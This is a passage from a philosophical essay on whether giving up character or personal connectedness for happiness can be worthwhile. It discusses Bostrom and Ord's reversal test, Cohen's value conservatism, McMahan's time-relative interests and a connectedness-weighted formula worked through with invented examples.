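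The shy man from the opening example may or may not be trading character for happiness. He could ask himself whether he would still want therapy if it made him bolder but no happier. If he would, because he wants to speak up at work and get to know people, happiness is a by-product. If a pill that stopped him minding his loneliness would satisfy him just as well, happiness is his goal. Most shy people probably have some of both motives. The rule could therefore allow therapy for one shy man and forbid it for another, although it would change them both in the same way.

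The depressed woman's reason for changing is happiness, because she wants the misery to stop. A defender of the rule can answer that depression is an illness that hides her character, and that recovery restores it. This answer works well if she fell ill at forty, but less well if she has been depressed since she was twelve and has no earlier adult character to return to. Her low opinion of herself and her expectation that things will go badly are then ways of judging and responding that she has had for most of her life. She will lose them if she recovers, whatever else antidepressants may do to personality, yet hardly anyone thinks she should stay ill to keep them.

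A cruel man who becomes kind usually does so for the sake of the people he has been hurting. He may end up less happy, since he now has a lot to be ashamed of. The rule doesn't apply to him, because happiness isn't his reason. But suppose he tries to become kind because he has read that kind people are happier. His motive is poor, but the rule would require him to stay cruel because of it, which is absurd.

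A defender could relax the rule to allow the loss of bad traits, or small losses of character in return for large gains in happiness. That is more sensible, but the defender would then accept trading character for happiness in principle, and would only have to decide how much loss a given gain justifies.

### Would it be better to be gloomier?

Refusing all change may still feel right, even to someone who can't defend it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest that people resist proposals to improve human beings because of status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. The same bias may also have swayed people's answers about the experience machine. One of Bostrom and Ord's examples is a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers who already had very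 reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service, and only 5.8% wanted the reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord are mainly interested in raising intelligence, but they say their test also applies to emotional well-being and to people's choices about their own lives. Under the test, someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse overall should also consider decreasing it. If they think this would be worse too, they believe the present amount is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. A quantity that can vary widely has few such points, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present amount were one of them. The person therefore owes an explanation, and if they can't give one, we have reason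 to suspect status quo bias.

A woman of middling temperament might say that becoming more cheerful would be bad because it would change her. Becoming gloomier would also change her, and make her miserable, so she must think her present mood is the best one for her. Her neighbour was born much more cheerful. If a middling mood is best for everyone, he has a reason to become gloomier, which few people would advise. If he should also stay as he is, then the best mood for each person is whichever one they happen to have. In that case she is objecting to change itself, and her objection doesn't depend on how cheerful it is good to be.

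She might be able to justify this. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that people could give for preferring things as they are:

- Evolution may already have set the quantity at the best level.
- The transition may cost more than it is worth.
- The change may be too risky.
- A very large change may turn someone into a different person, who would then get the benefit in their place.

The first explanation is weak for mood, because evolution favours whatever leaves the most offspring, and constant worry might do that while making people wretched. Bostrom and Ord answer the last one by saying that children also change profoundly as they grow up, and we don't think that is bad for them.

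Transition costs, the losses involved in making a change, are sometimes a good reason to refuse it. Bostrom and Ord see no net benefit in making everyone four inches taller, for instance, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height. The woman could likewise count losing her old temperament as a loss involved in becoming cheerful. But that loss would happen once, while she would be more cheerful for the rest of her life, so she would need to show that the loss is large.

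Bostrom and Ord devised a second test, the double reversal test, that takes such costs into account. In their example, a poison enters the water supply and lowers everyone's intelligence, and a gene therapy permanently raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison starts to disappear. A version about mood would run as follows:

1. The woman has to start taking a heart medicine that will make her gloomier. Another drug would permanently raise her mood by just enough to cancel the effect. She takes it and stays as she is.
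2. Years later she no longer needs the heart medicine. If she stops taking it and does nothing else, she will gradually become more cheerful than she has ever been.
3. She could prevent this by continuing with a medicine she doesn't need, or by finding some other way to keep her mood down.
4. If that would be foolish, then it is good for her to become more cheerful, even though it changes her. So there is a strong case for taking the mood drug even if she had never needed the heart medicine.

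The test works because "the status quo" can mean either her present mood or what will happen if she does nothing. She acts to keep her present mood in the first step and would have to act again to keep it in the third, but by then most people no longer care about keeping it.

She could reply that she objects only to changing herself, not to change that simply happens to her. Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be a moral difference between doing something and allowing it, and their tests are not meant to settle that. But the reply is odd from someone who refused the drug because her character was precious to her, since that would also give her a reason to prevent its loss from other causes.

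The real issue may be her attachment to her own temperament. Bostrom and Ord mention an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a bar of chocolate, and about 90% declined to swap. They concede that this may not be bias, because the students might have grown fond of what they had, and fondness isn't a mistake. They set such cases aside because they are concerned with what is good for the world, where one person's fondness carries little weight. Her fondness for her temperament is harder to set aside when the question is what is good for her.

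### Keeping what is valuable

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen turned this kind of attachment into a principle. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate this in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* by imagining that Michelangelo carved *David* from a unique material and could make an even better statue, of Eve, by destroying it and reusing the material. On Cohen's view he shouldn't, because *David* is valuable as the particular thing it is and not just for the amount of beauty it contains. Cohen calls this particular value and distinguishes it from personal value, which comes from a thing's relation to someone, as when a woman keeps her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one.

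A person's character could have both kinds, though Cohen was thinking about human nature in general when he asked whether we should use genetic manipulation to eliminate envy. He wrote that he wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to "the package" that makes human beings the creatures we cherish.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to answer Bostrom and Ord. Someone may reject a change in either direction because each would damage or destroy something valuable that already exists, which is the kind of reason the reversal test requires. Nebel gives the example of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. However good the new children are, Job has reason to regret losing the first ones. On this view, losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one, so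 people who weigh losses more heavily than gains aren't always making a mistake.

Nebel asks whether he would be better off as a great basketball player, which would require more athletic ambition and less love of philosophy. He is inclined to think that his present attitudes can legitimately affect the answer. If so, the woman and her cheerful neighbour could both be right to stay as they are, because the attitudes each already has would help determine what is better for them.

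Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since other reasons can outweigh the reason to conserve, which is sometimes very weak. He discusses Dale Dorsey's case of Erin, who fails as a dancer, takes up painting and trains herself to prefer it. If she learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all, her idea of herself as a painter would give her some reason not to go back, but perhaps not much.

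Cohen's principle protects only existing things that have some value. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road with no cost or confusion. Many people would see no reason to refuse just because the British drive on the left now. The depressed woman's hopelessness and the cruel man's cruelty also seem to have no value, so the principle would not protect them.

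Cohen's followers could try to protect such traits in two other ways. They could appeal to personal value, since the hopelessness is at least hers. But as Pugh and colleagues point out, this doesn't apply to people who don't value the trait, and people who want to be rid of their shyness or depression usually don't. They could also argue that the trait is tied to something good. A novelist's melancholy, for example, may be bound up with whatever makes her books good, so losing one would risk the other. This is probably true of some people, but they would have to show it for each trait. Cohen's remark about envy also leaves room for removing some of our bad features, since he objected only to removing all of them.

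Pugh and colleagues describe a man called Charles, whose pathological envy is wrecking his marriage. Therapy hasn't helped, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He gives up part of his character to keep a marriage that matters far more to him, so Cohen's principle supports the change. The shy man and the depressed woman may have similar reasons. A long depression can destroy friendships, and treating it may be the only way to conserve them.

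So the principle protects the valuable parts of a character, and the rest only where the valuable parts depend on it. It also allows the valuable parts to develop. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it is without remaining exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college has acquired plumbing and electricity and is still All Souls, whereas a modern glass tower in the main quad would spoil it. Gaining confidence might similarly change the shy man while preserving what is valuable in his character, whereas the electrode comes closer to destroying a character altogether.

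Cohen thought that a large enough gain could justify replacing something valuable, though we should still lament the loss, but he didn't say how large the gain must be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier version of Cohen's paper, in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far his principle should guide us when it conflicts with other truths. The principle may still allow us to weigh one value against another. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge everything by its consequences can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as a source of value. A character with forty years of history would then be worth more than a new one with the same traits, but enough bliss could still outweigh it.

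### The same character for three hundred years

Keeping one's character also has a drawback that grows with time. The philosopher Bernard Williams described it in a 1973 essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Thanks to an elixir, she has lived for more than three hundred years, and she is so bored that she no longer wants to go on. Williams thought that anyone with a settled character would eventually end up like her, because everything that could happen to someone with that character and matter to them would already have happened. She could escape boredom by changing until new things interested her, but it would be unclear why she should look forward to that life, since it wouldn't satisfy anything she cares about now.

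The psychologist Shimon Edelman (2018) replies to the first half of this argument in *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*. He argues that animals in complex environments need to predict what will happen, and that curiosity helps them learn to do it. Evolution has therefore given us a drive to seek out new things, which could keep boredom away for as long as there are new things to find. This seems right, but it doesn't help anyone who refuses to change. A woman could stay curious for three centuries only by taking up new interests and dropping old ones, and her interests are part of her character.

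Edelman thinks that endless novelty creates its own problem. He describes a day's walk through a narrow canyon in Utah, where every bend held a surprise and he wished the day would never end. If he had walked it again the next morning, the surprises would have gone. By happiness he means this sort of brief joy in discovery, which comes only now and then because people get used to whatever is always available. He also assumes that any memory has a limited capacity, and that a person's identity consists partly of their accumulated memories. Someone who lives for many times the normal span and keeps finding joy in new experiences must therefore eventually lose old memories, and part of their identity with them. Someone who keeps the old memories will have no room for new ones, and may be contented but will have little joy. So people can have any two of a lasting identity, happiness and an endless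 life, but not all three. Unlimited memory wouldn't solve the problem, because centuries of new experience would still change a person beyond recognition.

Edelman's "identity" is closer to connectedness than to numerical identity. He admits that the conflict disappears for anyone who is content to let their identity change. The conflict also depends on his narrow definition of happiness. Many people enjoy the same garden every spring, and their enjoyment is not obviously mere contentment.

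A surgeon's electrode would avoid the conflict, because the bliss it gives doesn't depend on anything new, so the wirehead never has to overwrite an old memory. They could live forever in bliss and remember their whole past, yet no longer care about anyone in it. Williams had already remarked that one could make an immortal man content by removing his awareness of other interests and possibilities, and Edelman thinks that anyone changed in this way would no longer be human. The wirehead's bliss also isn't happiness in Edelman's sense, since it involves no discovery. But most people would recoil from it even with every memory intact, so they must be afraid of losing more than memory.

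### From therapy to the electrode

The depressed woman's recovery refutes the rule against ever giving up character for happiness, but it doesn't show that such changes are always worth making. More cheerfulness could improve someone's life up to a point and then make it worse, as each further gain took away more of what she valued. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they missed a way of meeting its burden of proof.

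A woman who refuses the electrode can pass the test. She thinks weaker attachments and worse judgement would be bad for her, but she would be glad to have deeper attachments and better judgement. So she doesn't believe she already has exactly the right amount of either, and she has no lucky coincidence to explain. She is refusing to lose things she would like more of, and the depressed woman can't say that about her hopelessness.

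## Does a happier self count for less the more it differs?

Even if it can be right to give up some character for happiness, we still have to decide how much happiness would justify a given loss of character. One proposal is that a future gain counts for a person only in proportion to her connectedness with the later self who enjoys it. The happiness of a slightly changed self would then count almost in full. A wirehead's bliss would count for very little, because so little of the person who agreed to the operation would be left to enjoy it. Therapy would therefore be a good trade and wireheading a terrible one, even though both give up some character for happiness.

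### Surviving as two people

The idea comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that numerical identity isn't what people should care about in their own survival. His main example is a man who divides. As McMahan tells it in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, one of three identical triplets is dying of his injuries, while his brothers have living bodies but have lost both cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon transplants one of the dying man's hemispheres into each brother. People can survive the loss of a hemisphere, so if there had been only one transplant, the man would have lived on in that brother's body. After two transplants, he can't be both of the people who wake up, and neither has a better claim to be him, so he no longer exists. Yet each remembers his life and shares his character, and Parfit concluded that the man has kept most of what matters in survival.

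Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters is connectedness and continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of connections. A woman of seventy who has forgotten her seventh birthday is still continuous with the child if she remembers being thirty, when she could still remember the party. Connectedness fades with gradual change, even though continuity can last through almost any amount of it.

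Sidgwick held that, uncertainty aside, a person's feelings next year should matter to her as much as her feelings in the next minute. Parfit imagined that he would have one day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. He is far more closely connected to himself tomorrow than to himself in forty years. He concluded that if connectedness is one of his reasons for caring about his future, it can't be irrational to care less about the later pain. This discount depends on how much he will have changed, not on how long he has to wait, so it isn't impatience. It would ordinarily hardly affect next month, but a surgeon with an electrode could change someone more in an afternoon than most people change in forty years.

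Parfit argued that a person can reasonably care less about some parts of her future, even though all of them are equally hers. In his analogy, all our relatives are equally our relatives, and since Darwin we have known that these include birds, but nobody thinks birds should inherit as much as our children.

Parfit claimed only that people may discount their futures in this way, so his version permits someone to accept the electrode as well as to refuse it. He admitted a further weakness, which is that a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it is likely to kill him painfully, might say that he is not very connected to the old man who will suffer. Parfit wanted to be able to call some discount rates too steep, and he saw that his theory needed to explain why they are.

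### The Cure

McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, goes further and uses connectedness to work out what a person has reason to want. In his central example, the Cure, a twenty-year-old learns that she has a disease that will kill her within five years, without causing pain or disability. A treatment reliably cures it but also erases all her memories and radically changes her personality. Earlier patients have almost always lived long, happy lives afterward, with desires and values profoundly unlike their old ones. She can expect about sixty more years if she is treated, and those years alone would be better than her whole life without the treatment, including the twenty years she has already lived.

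McMahan thinks most people would at least doubt the wisdom of taking the treatment, and that many would be deeply opposed. He suggests that they are reluctant because the woman would become a stranger to her present self, and this future is too much like somebody else's. The reason can't be that the treatment would kill her, since on his view a person goes on existing as long as enough of her brain survives to support consciousness, so the happy woman of eighty would be the same individual.

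McMahan measures how strong a stake someone now has in a future good by multiplying the value the good will have for her when it comes by a number for how strongly she is now related to her future self. The number is 1 when the relation is as strong as possible and a fraction when it is weaker. He calls the product her time-relative interest. He contrasts it with her interests in the traditional sense, which depend on what would make her life as a whole better. The Cure is in the young woman's interests in the traditional sense but may not be in her time-relative interest.

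This gives hedonists a new way to justify refusing the electrode. They can agree that the wirehead's life would be the best one available, and that pleasure alone makes it so, but deny that the person choosing has much of a stake in it. They must then give up the idea that choosing what is worse for oneself is always irrational, a consequence Parfit accepted.

If every year of life is equally good, refusing the Cure gives the woman five years at nearly full value, and taking it gives her sixty at a discount. Refusal makes sense only if her connectedness with the later woman is below 5/60, or about 8%. It might well be that low, since the later woman would have new values and none of her memories. If she had only a week to live, though, connectedness would have to be below about 0.03% for refusal to make sense. Many people who would refuse the Cure with five years left would presumably take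 it with a week left, as the proposal predicts.

Their refusals don't prove that connectedness is the reason. Some may be picturing the parents she would no longer recognise, although her parents would lose her either way. McMahan also supports the theory with beliefs about death at the very start of life. A late fetus that dies loses more years than anyone else, yet most people don't think its death is a terrible tragedy for the fetus itself. McMahan explains this by its weak connection with the adult it would have become. He concedes that it is somewhat circular to use this belief to support the theory and the theory to defend the belief, but he thinks each makes the other more credible.

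### Calculating the threshold

The philosopher Richard Chappell, who calls McMahan's account "neat" in *Stacking time relative interests* (2019), has applied the same thought to changes in a person's values. He argues that the more someone manipulates his values, the less the future person is him. A gain in welfare therefore benefits that person only if it outweighs the loss of identity, which Chappell treats as a matter of degree, like connectedness. He adds that manipulation from outside probably disrupts a person more than voluntary or natural development does.

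Dan Hendrycks, a researcher in AI safety, turned the idea into a formula, which he devised to work out what an AI has reason to care about and then applied to people. In *Eigenism* (2026), Hendrycks proposes that a rational agent adds up everyone's well-being, weighted by how connected each of them is to the agent:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here c is connectedness and w is well-being, which can mean pleasure or anything else that makes a life good. The sum includes other people because a spouse or a child also carries some of a person's values and history. Hendrycks uses the formula to distinguish growth from self-betrayal. Growing up changes a person but preserves enough of her for the later flourishing to count as hers. If she abandons her deepest values for money or comfort, the rewards go to someone else. He explains the reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine in the same way,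 since the person in the tank would be "a happy shell that merely used to be you."

The formula yields a threshold for one person's choice if we leave everybody else out and suppose that both futures are equally long. Let w be her well-being if she stays as she is, w′ her well-being after the change, and c′ her connectedness with the changed self. Her connectedness with her unchanged self is 1, so staying is worth w to her now, and changing is worth c′w′. She should accept if

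c′w′ > w, which means c′ > w/w′.

The least acceptable connectedness is therefore w/w′. If a change would double her well-being, she can afford to lose up to half her connectedness.

Setting the starting figure at 1 is a simplification. In Hendrycks's estimates, which he calls illustrative, the present self scores 0.577, because family, friends and others account for the rest. Dividing both sides by 0.577 doesn't change the comparison. Ordinary ageing doesn't change it either, as long as it lowers the scores of both futures by the same proportion.

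The figures below are invented. On the scale used, zero is a life neither good nor bad, and the person making the choice currently has a well-being of 5.

| Change | Connectedness (c′) | Well-being (w′) | Worth to her now (c′w′) | Least acceptable connectedness | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood lift | 0.95 | 7 | 6.65 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Remade self | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.56 | No |
| Electrode | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 0.05 | No |
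| Stronger electrode | 0.02 | 300 | 6 | 0.017 | Yes |

The mood lift passes easily. The remade self would be happier still, but too little of that happiness counts for the change to pass. The weaker electrode fails even though it would make her twenty times better off.

Chappell doesn't explain how to weigh the gain against the loss, but the same inequality offers one way to do it. It can be rearranged as

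w′ − w > (1 − c′)w′.

The left side is her gain in well-being, and the right side is the part of her new well-being that doesn't count for her. For the remade self, the gain is 4 and the loss 4.5. For the weaker electrode, they are 95 and 98. The proposal depends on the loss growing with her new well-being. Suppose instead that each percentage point of lost connectedness carried the same penalty, however happy she became. For her to refuse a gain of 95 that took 98% of her connectedness, the penalty for losing all of it would have to be at least 97. The mood lift takes 5% of her connectedness, so its penalty would be nearly 5 for a gain of 2, and she would have to refuse that too.

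The threshold also depends on how well off someone already is. Suppose the depressed woman's well-being is 1 and recovery would raise it to 7. The lowest connectedness she should accept is 1/7, or about 0.14, so recovery is worth having even if it replaces most of her character. That seems right, though the rule against ever trading character for happiness would forbid it. But the weaker electrode is worth 2 to her, more than her current 1, so she should accept it if no other treatment worked. If her well-being is below zero, there is no threshold, because any future that isn't itself bad is better than the one she has, however little of her character remains.

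### Enough bliss

At a connectedness of 0.02, the electrode becomes acceptable once it offers more than 250 units. At 0.001, the threshold rises to 5,000. Unless the loss of connectedness is total, some amount of happiness is always enough to make the electrode acceptable. If w is the total for a whole life, the engineer can increase it without making the pleasure more intense, since a wirehead who lives three times as long on the weaker electrode will reach 300 units. On McMahan's version, enough happiness may justify even a total loss of character, because he thinks bare continuity of consciousness justifies some minimal concern about the future.

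A defender can accept this. Three hundred units is sixty times the person's current well-being. Nobody can imagine that much pleasure, so our recoil from the trade is weak evidence about it, as it was for the oyster's 77,000 years. But the defender then has a rate for exchanging character for happiness and no limit on how much character she should give up.

McMahan himself seems to have doubts about very large gains. He imagines a genetic therapy that suddenly makes a person godlike, with an unimaginably higher character, and says it isn't obvious that this would be in the person's time-relative interest. If we only had to multiply the good by the discount, an unimaginably great good should make up for nearly any discount.

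McMahan also describes a creature much like a fully wireheaded person. Its brain has a well-developed pleasure centre and little else, and most of its experiences are extremely pleasant. It remembers nothing from a few seconds ago and has no beliefs, desires or character traits. McMahan thinks there is almost no reason, for the creature's own sake, to want it to go on living. Each pleasant moment may have some value, but he finds it less plausible that the moments add up to something of great value, because nothing in the creature's mind connects them. If he is right, 300 may be the wrong figure for a wirehead whose mind contains nothing but pleasure. A hedonist would object that pleasures can be added together without being connected. The argument also wouldn't apply if the electrode left its user able to remember.

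### Fear of torture

If connectedness discounts future pleasure, it should discount future pain as well. Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) describes a case that makes this hard to believe. Williams imagines a captor telling him that he will be tortured tomorrow. The captor then gradually adds that before the torture, Williams will forget the announcement and everything else he can now remember. He will instead have apparent memories that fit another living person's past, because they will come from that person's brain. Williams says he would still fear the pain, and would now dread a kind of madness as well.

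He thinks the fear rests on a sound principle, that he could feel pain tomorrow whatever psychological state he is in, except for states such as unconsciousness in which nobody feels pain.

The proposal implies that he should be much less afraid. If the torture scores −100 and the captor's interference leaves a connectedness of 0.02, the prospect counts as only −2. The proposal also implies that a prisoner who couldn't escape the torture should beg for his mind to be erased first. A similar problem arises in ordinary medicine. McMahan points out that if the last stages of Alzheimer's disease often brought great pain, most people would see this as a further reason to dread it, even though almost no connection with the earlier person would be left by then.

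Williams's principle doesn't cover every evil. A man terrified of heights has reason to fear finding himself on a mountain tomorrow, but much less reason if he learns he will have lost the phobia by then. That evil depends on his character in a way that the torture doesn't. Electrode bliss seems to resemble the torture, since it doesn't depend on what the wirehead remembers or cares about. So if Williams is right to fear the pain in full, someone offered the electrode should perhaps look forward to the bliss in full, without the discount that was supposed to protect her character.

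In his later essay McMahan accepts that it would be rational to fear the torture even if his whole psychology were erased first. He thinks continuity of consciousness is enough to justify concern about extreme suffering in the immediate future, but justifies much less concern, if any, about future benefits or more distant events. Discounting the bliss but not the torture requires such a distinction. The bliss would start as soon as the surgeon switched on the current, so distance in time can't justify discounting it, and the proposal depends entirely on a difference between pleasure and pain. Many people do think it more urgent to prevent agony than to provide ecstasy, but that view is about how much pain matters. It doesn't explain why changes that make future pleasure almost a stranger's would leave future pain the person's own.

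Another possible reply is that fear is a poor guide here. Williams begins with a similar case that points the other way. Two people enter a machine, and each body comes out with the other's memories and character. One body will then receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. If both people choose selfishly beforehand, it seems wise for each to want the money to go to the body that will have their own memories. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, describes Williams's finding as a conflict between points of view. Imagining such a case from the inside suggests that people go where their bodies go, while imagining it from the outside suggests that they go where their psychology goes. Hummel (2018), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that practical concerns contaminate our intuitions about a range of these cases. But the choice about the electrode is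 practical and has to be made from the inside, so her fear can't be dismissed merely because it belongs to that point of view.

According to Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023), Williams also used fear to argue that survival is all or nothing. McMahan can agree, since he doesn't think identity comes in degrees either. In his view, only the strength of a person's reason to care about what happens to her later comes in degrees.

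### The wirehead who remembers everything

The table lists the electrode's connectedness as 0.02 but doesn't show how that number was derived. Hendrycks suggests treating a person's identity as a collection of separate pieces of information. An individual's connectedness is the share of those pieces he or she carries, with the credit for each piece divided among everyone who has it. Private memories therefore count for a great deal, while knowing English counts for almost nothing because hundreds of millions of people share it.

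Suppose the surgeon's electrode would leave a woman all her memories. If memories make up 60% of her identity on this measure, her connectedness can't fall below 0.6, and the weaker electrode is worth at least 60 to her, so she should accept it. She should accept it even if memories make up only a little over 5% of her identity. Hendrycks would not welcome this result, since he describes the user of the experience machine as a near-stranger who has lost touch with her projects and relationships. But he allows that there may be better ways to measure connectedness.

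McMahan's measure is less tidy but a little more helpful. He thinks the unity of a mind over time depends on how much of it lasts, how rich it is, and how far its earlier and later states refer to one another, as when someone forms an intention and later carries it out. A wirehead would carry out nothing she had planned. But memories also refer to earlier states, so a wirehead with a perfect memory would still score well on part of the measure.

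A measure of how much a person has changed could count only her values and personality. *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins 2019) defines a radical change as a change in several of a person's core values or in some deeper feature of her psychology, such as her personality. The wirehead who keeps her memories has changed radically in this sense. But a measure that ignored memory would count an amnesiac who kept her temperament and values as fully the same self. McMahan discusses Clive Wearing, a musician who could remember nothing for more than a minute or so after a brain infection, and believes that Wearing's basis for caring about his own future was radically diminished.

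A better measure might score memory and values separately and multiply the scores, so that losing nearly all of either brings the total close to zero. The wirehead with intact memories would then score 1 for memory and perhaps 0.02 for values, giving a total of 0.02, the original figure. But this measure treats all values alike, and a woman who loses her taste for opera has surely lost less than one who stops loving her children.

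### Growing up and becoming kind

A happy six-year-old has a well-being of 5. As an adult he would have 7, but his connectedness with that adult is only 0.1. If a drug could keep him exactly as he is for the rest of a normal lifespan, then on the proposal taking it would be worth 5 to him and growing up only 0.7 (7 × 0.1), so he would have a strong reason to take it. The rule against all change failed because it had much the same absurd implication.

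McMahan considers the objection that his theory makes personal growth undesirable, and he gives two replies. First, people usually improve through their own efforts. A man who works for years to control his temper severs some connections with his past, but he creates others by becoming what he set out to be, and these may unify his life more deeply than if he had never changed. Second, when an improvement happens without such effort, the gain can still easily outweigh the loss, because McMahan thinks that even a dramatic religious conversion weakens a person's unity only slightly.

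Both replies are plausible for adults, but neither works for the boy. Children don't set out to become the particular adults they turn into, and the change between six and thirty is large. McMahan could also appeal to the interests a person will have later, which he counts when discussing injuries before birth. But a boy who stays six never acquires an adult's interests, so the drug frustrates none of them. Judging growing up one year at a time might help, since each year's change could be acceptable even though the whole change is not, but the same method might also justify reaching the electrode by small steps.

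The reply about effort could also support getting the electrode. A man who saved for ten years to buy the operation would fulfil his deepest wish by having it. McMahan could fairly answer that the operation creates one new connection but destroys thousands, whereas someone who learns patience keeps most of his old ones.

The cruel man who becomes kind presents a different difficulty. Suppose his well-being falls from 5 to 4 and his connectedness to 0.8. His life after the change is then worth only 3.2 to him, compared with 5 if he stays cruel, so he should stay cruel. For Parfit and McMahan, this shows only that his reasons for changing aren't self-interested. This answer is harder for Hendrycks to give, because he wants self-interest, properly understood, to provide many of our reasons for acting morally. His formula includes other people, but he estimates a spouse's weight at 0.093 and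 the self's at 0.577, so a spouse counts about 16% as much. If the man's wife were the only other person affected, she would have to gain more than 11 units to make up for his loss of 1.8, which is over twice the well-being he started with. Hendrycks can add that guilt and social disapproval lower the cruel man's own well-being, but some cruel people feel little guilt and have plenty of friends.

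### Minimums and caps

The simplest fix is to set a minimum connectedness and refuse any change that falls below it, however much happiness it would bring. A minimum of 0.3 would rule out both electrodes in the table. It would also rule out the Cure for a woman with only a week to live, and growing up if the only alternative were to stay six. It is hard to see why enough happiness could justify a change that leaves connectedness at 0.31 when no amount could justify one that leaves it at 0.29.

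A related fix is to ignore small losses of connectedness and discount only very large ones. Parfit considers the view that connectedness never falls far enough in an ordinary life to justify caring less about the future, and he rejects it as a requirement of rationality. But since he permits discounting without requiring it, someone could still choose to discount only the electrode. The mood lift and most moral improvement would then count in full. So would the remade self, which would be worth 9 and become a good trade. She would still have to decide where very large losses begin, and she would still accept an electrode that offered enough happiness to outweigh the discount.

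One way to make the discount steeper is to square connectedness before multiplying. The mood lift would still pass, at about 6.3, and the stronger electrode would fall from 6 to 0.12. But an electrode that delivered more than 12,500 units would still pass. Squaring would also make growing up look even worse.

A cap on well-being works better in one respect, because it sets a minimum connectedness without anyone having to choose it. If no life can be worth more than 100, someone whose well-being is 5 should never accept a connectedness below 5/100, or 0.05. For the depressed woman, whose well-being is 1, the minimum would be 0.01. People with more to lose should therefore guard their characters more closely, which is sensible. But a cap of 100 still permits very large losses of connectedness. To stop a person at 5 from ever giving up more than half her connectedness, the cap would have to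 be 10, so no possible life could be more than twice as good as hers.

Hendrycks offers an optional version of his formula that can act as a cap. It makes each further unit of well-being count for less, because a rational agent might care more about relieving agony than about creating extra ecstasy. He has in mind cases where some people are worse off than others, but the same adjustment can be applied to a single life. The logarithmic version replaces well-being, w, with the natural logarithm of w + 1. The mood lift still passes and the remade self still fails, while an electrode with a connectedness of 0.02 would need about 8 × 10³⁸ units of well-being to pass. That is unattainable in practice, but it is not an absolute limit. A steeper version replaces w with 1 − 1/(w + 1), which never exceeds 1. This rules out the electrode completely, but someone whose well-being is 5 could then never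 accept a connectedness below 0.83, and even the mood lift narrowly fails, at 0.831 against 0.833.

A hedonist would also need a reason for the curve. If w already measures how good a life is, the two-hundredth unit should be worth as much as the second. Bramble's claim about purely repeated pleasure would be such a reason, but only if the pleasure from the electrode never varied.

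## Whose preferences decide, those before the change or after?

Discounting a later self's happiness according to how closely she is connected to the present self ignores what either self thinks of the change. Another approach is to accept a change of character only if the person who undergoes it approves. But people can dread a change and be delighted with it afterwards, because it has altered what they approve of.

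### Arneson's pill

In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would change what he wants. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are so easy to get that he would have more of what he wants over his lifetime.

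Some of readers' reluctance may be contempt for television. St Jules (2024), in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, avoids this by giving the man a passion for learning about the world. He would abandon Sam, his friends and his career, live modestly, and spend most of his time happily reading about science. St Jules also stipulates that the man's present life is already very good, and that the pill would improve it by every general measure based on his own attitudes, including pleasure. He would have no false beliefs about his new life, unlike someone in Nozick's tank, and he would still have interests and judgement, unlike the surgeon's patient.

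If well-being is total satisfaction, the pill is good for him if it raises that total. Suppose he has forty years left, and his satisfaction would be 7 units a year without the pill and 9 with it. He gets 280 units if he refuses and 360 if he accepts. The frustration of his old desires might reduce the second figure, but a stronger pill could make up the difference. Some theorists wouldn't subtract anything, because they think getting something benefits people only while they want it, and he will no longer want Sam. By the same arithmetic, a stranger would benefit him by secretly putting the pill in his coffee. Utilitarians have practical reasons to forbid this, since it would destroy trust and strangers are often wrong about what is good for people. St Jules accepts these reasons, but they don't make the pill bad for the man.

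John Rawls complained in 1982 that theories like this reduce people to "bare persons", who will consider any new aim and give up any attachment or loyalty that stands in the way of more satisfaction. A bare person married to Sam would leave as soon as somebody found him a more satisfying life, which is hard to call love. But this complaint is about what sort of people we should be, and doesn't show that the pill would be worse for a man who took it. A utilitarian can agree that people with firm attachments usually have better lives. It would then be good for the man to be someone who would refuse the pill, even if taking it would be better still.

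### Honouring present attachments

Dale Dorsey, who devised the case of Erin the dancer, thinks people have reason to honour what they already value. In *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), he describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, or take a pill that will make her permanently prefer being a pilot. As Heathwood (2024) explains in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent.

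Dorsey denies that Faith's preference to remain a pilot can count in favour of taking the pill, because she will have that preference only if she takes it. On Heathwood's reading, Dorsey does count preferences from other times in her life, including the past, provided that she has them whatever she chooses.

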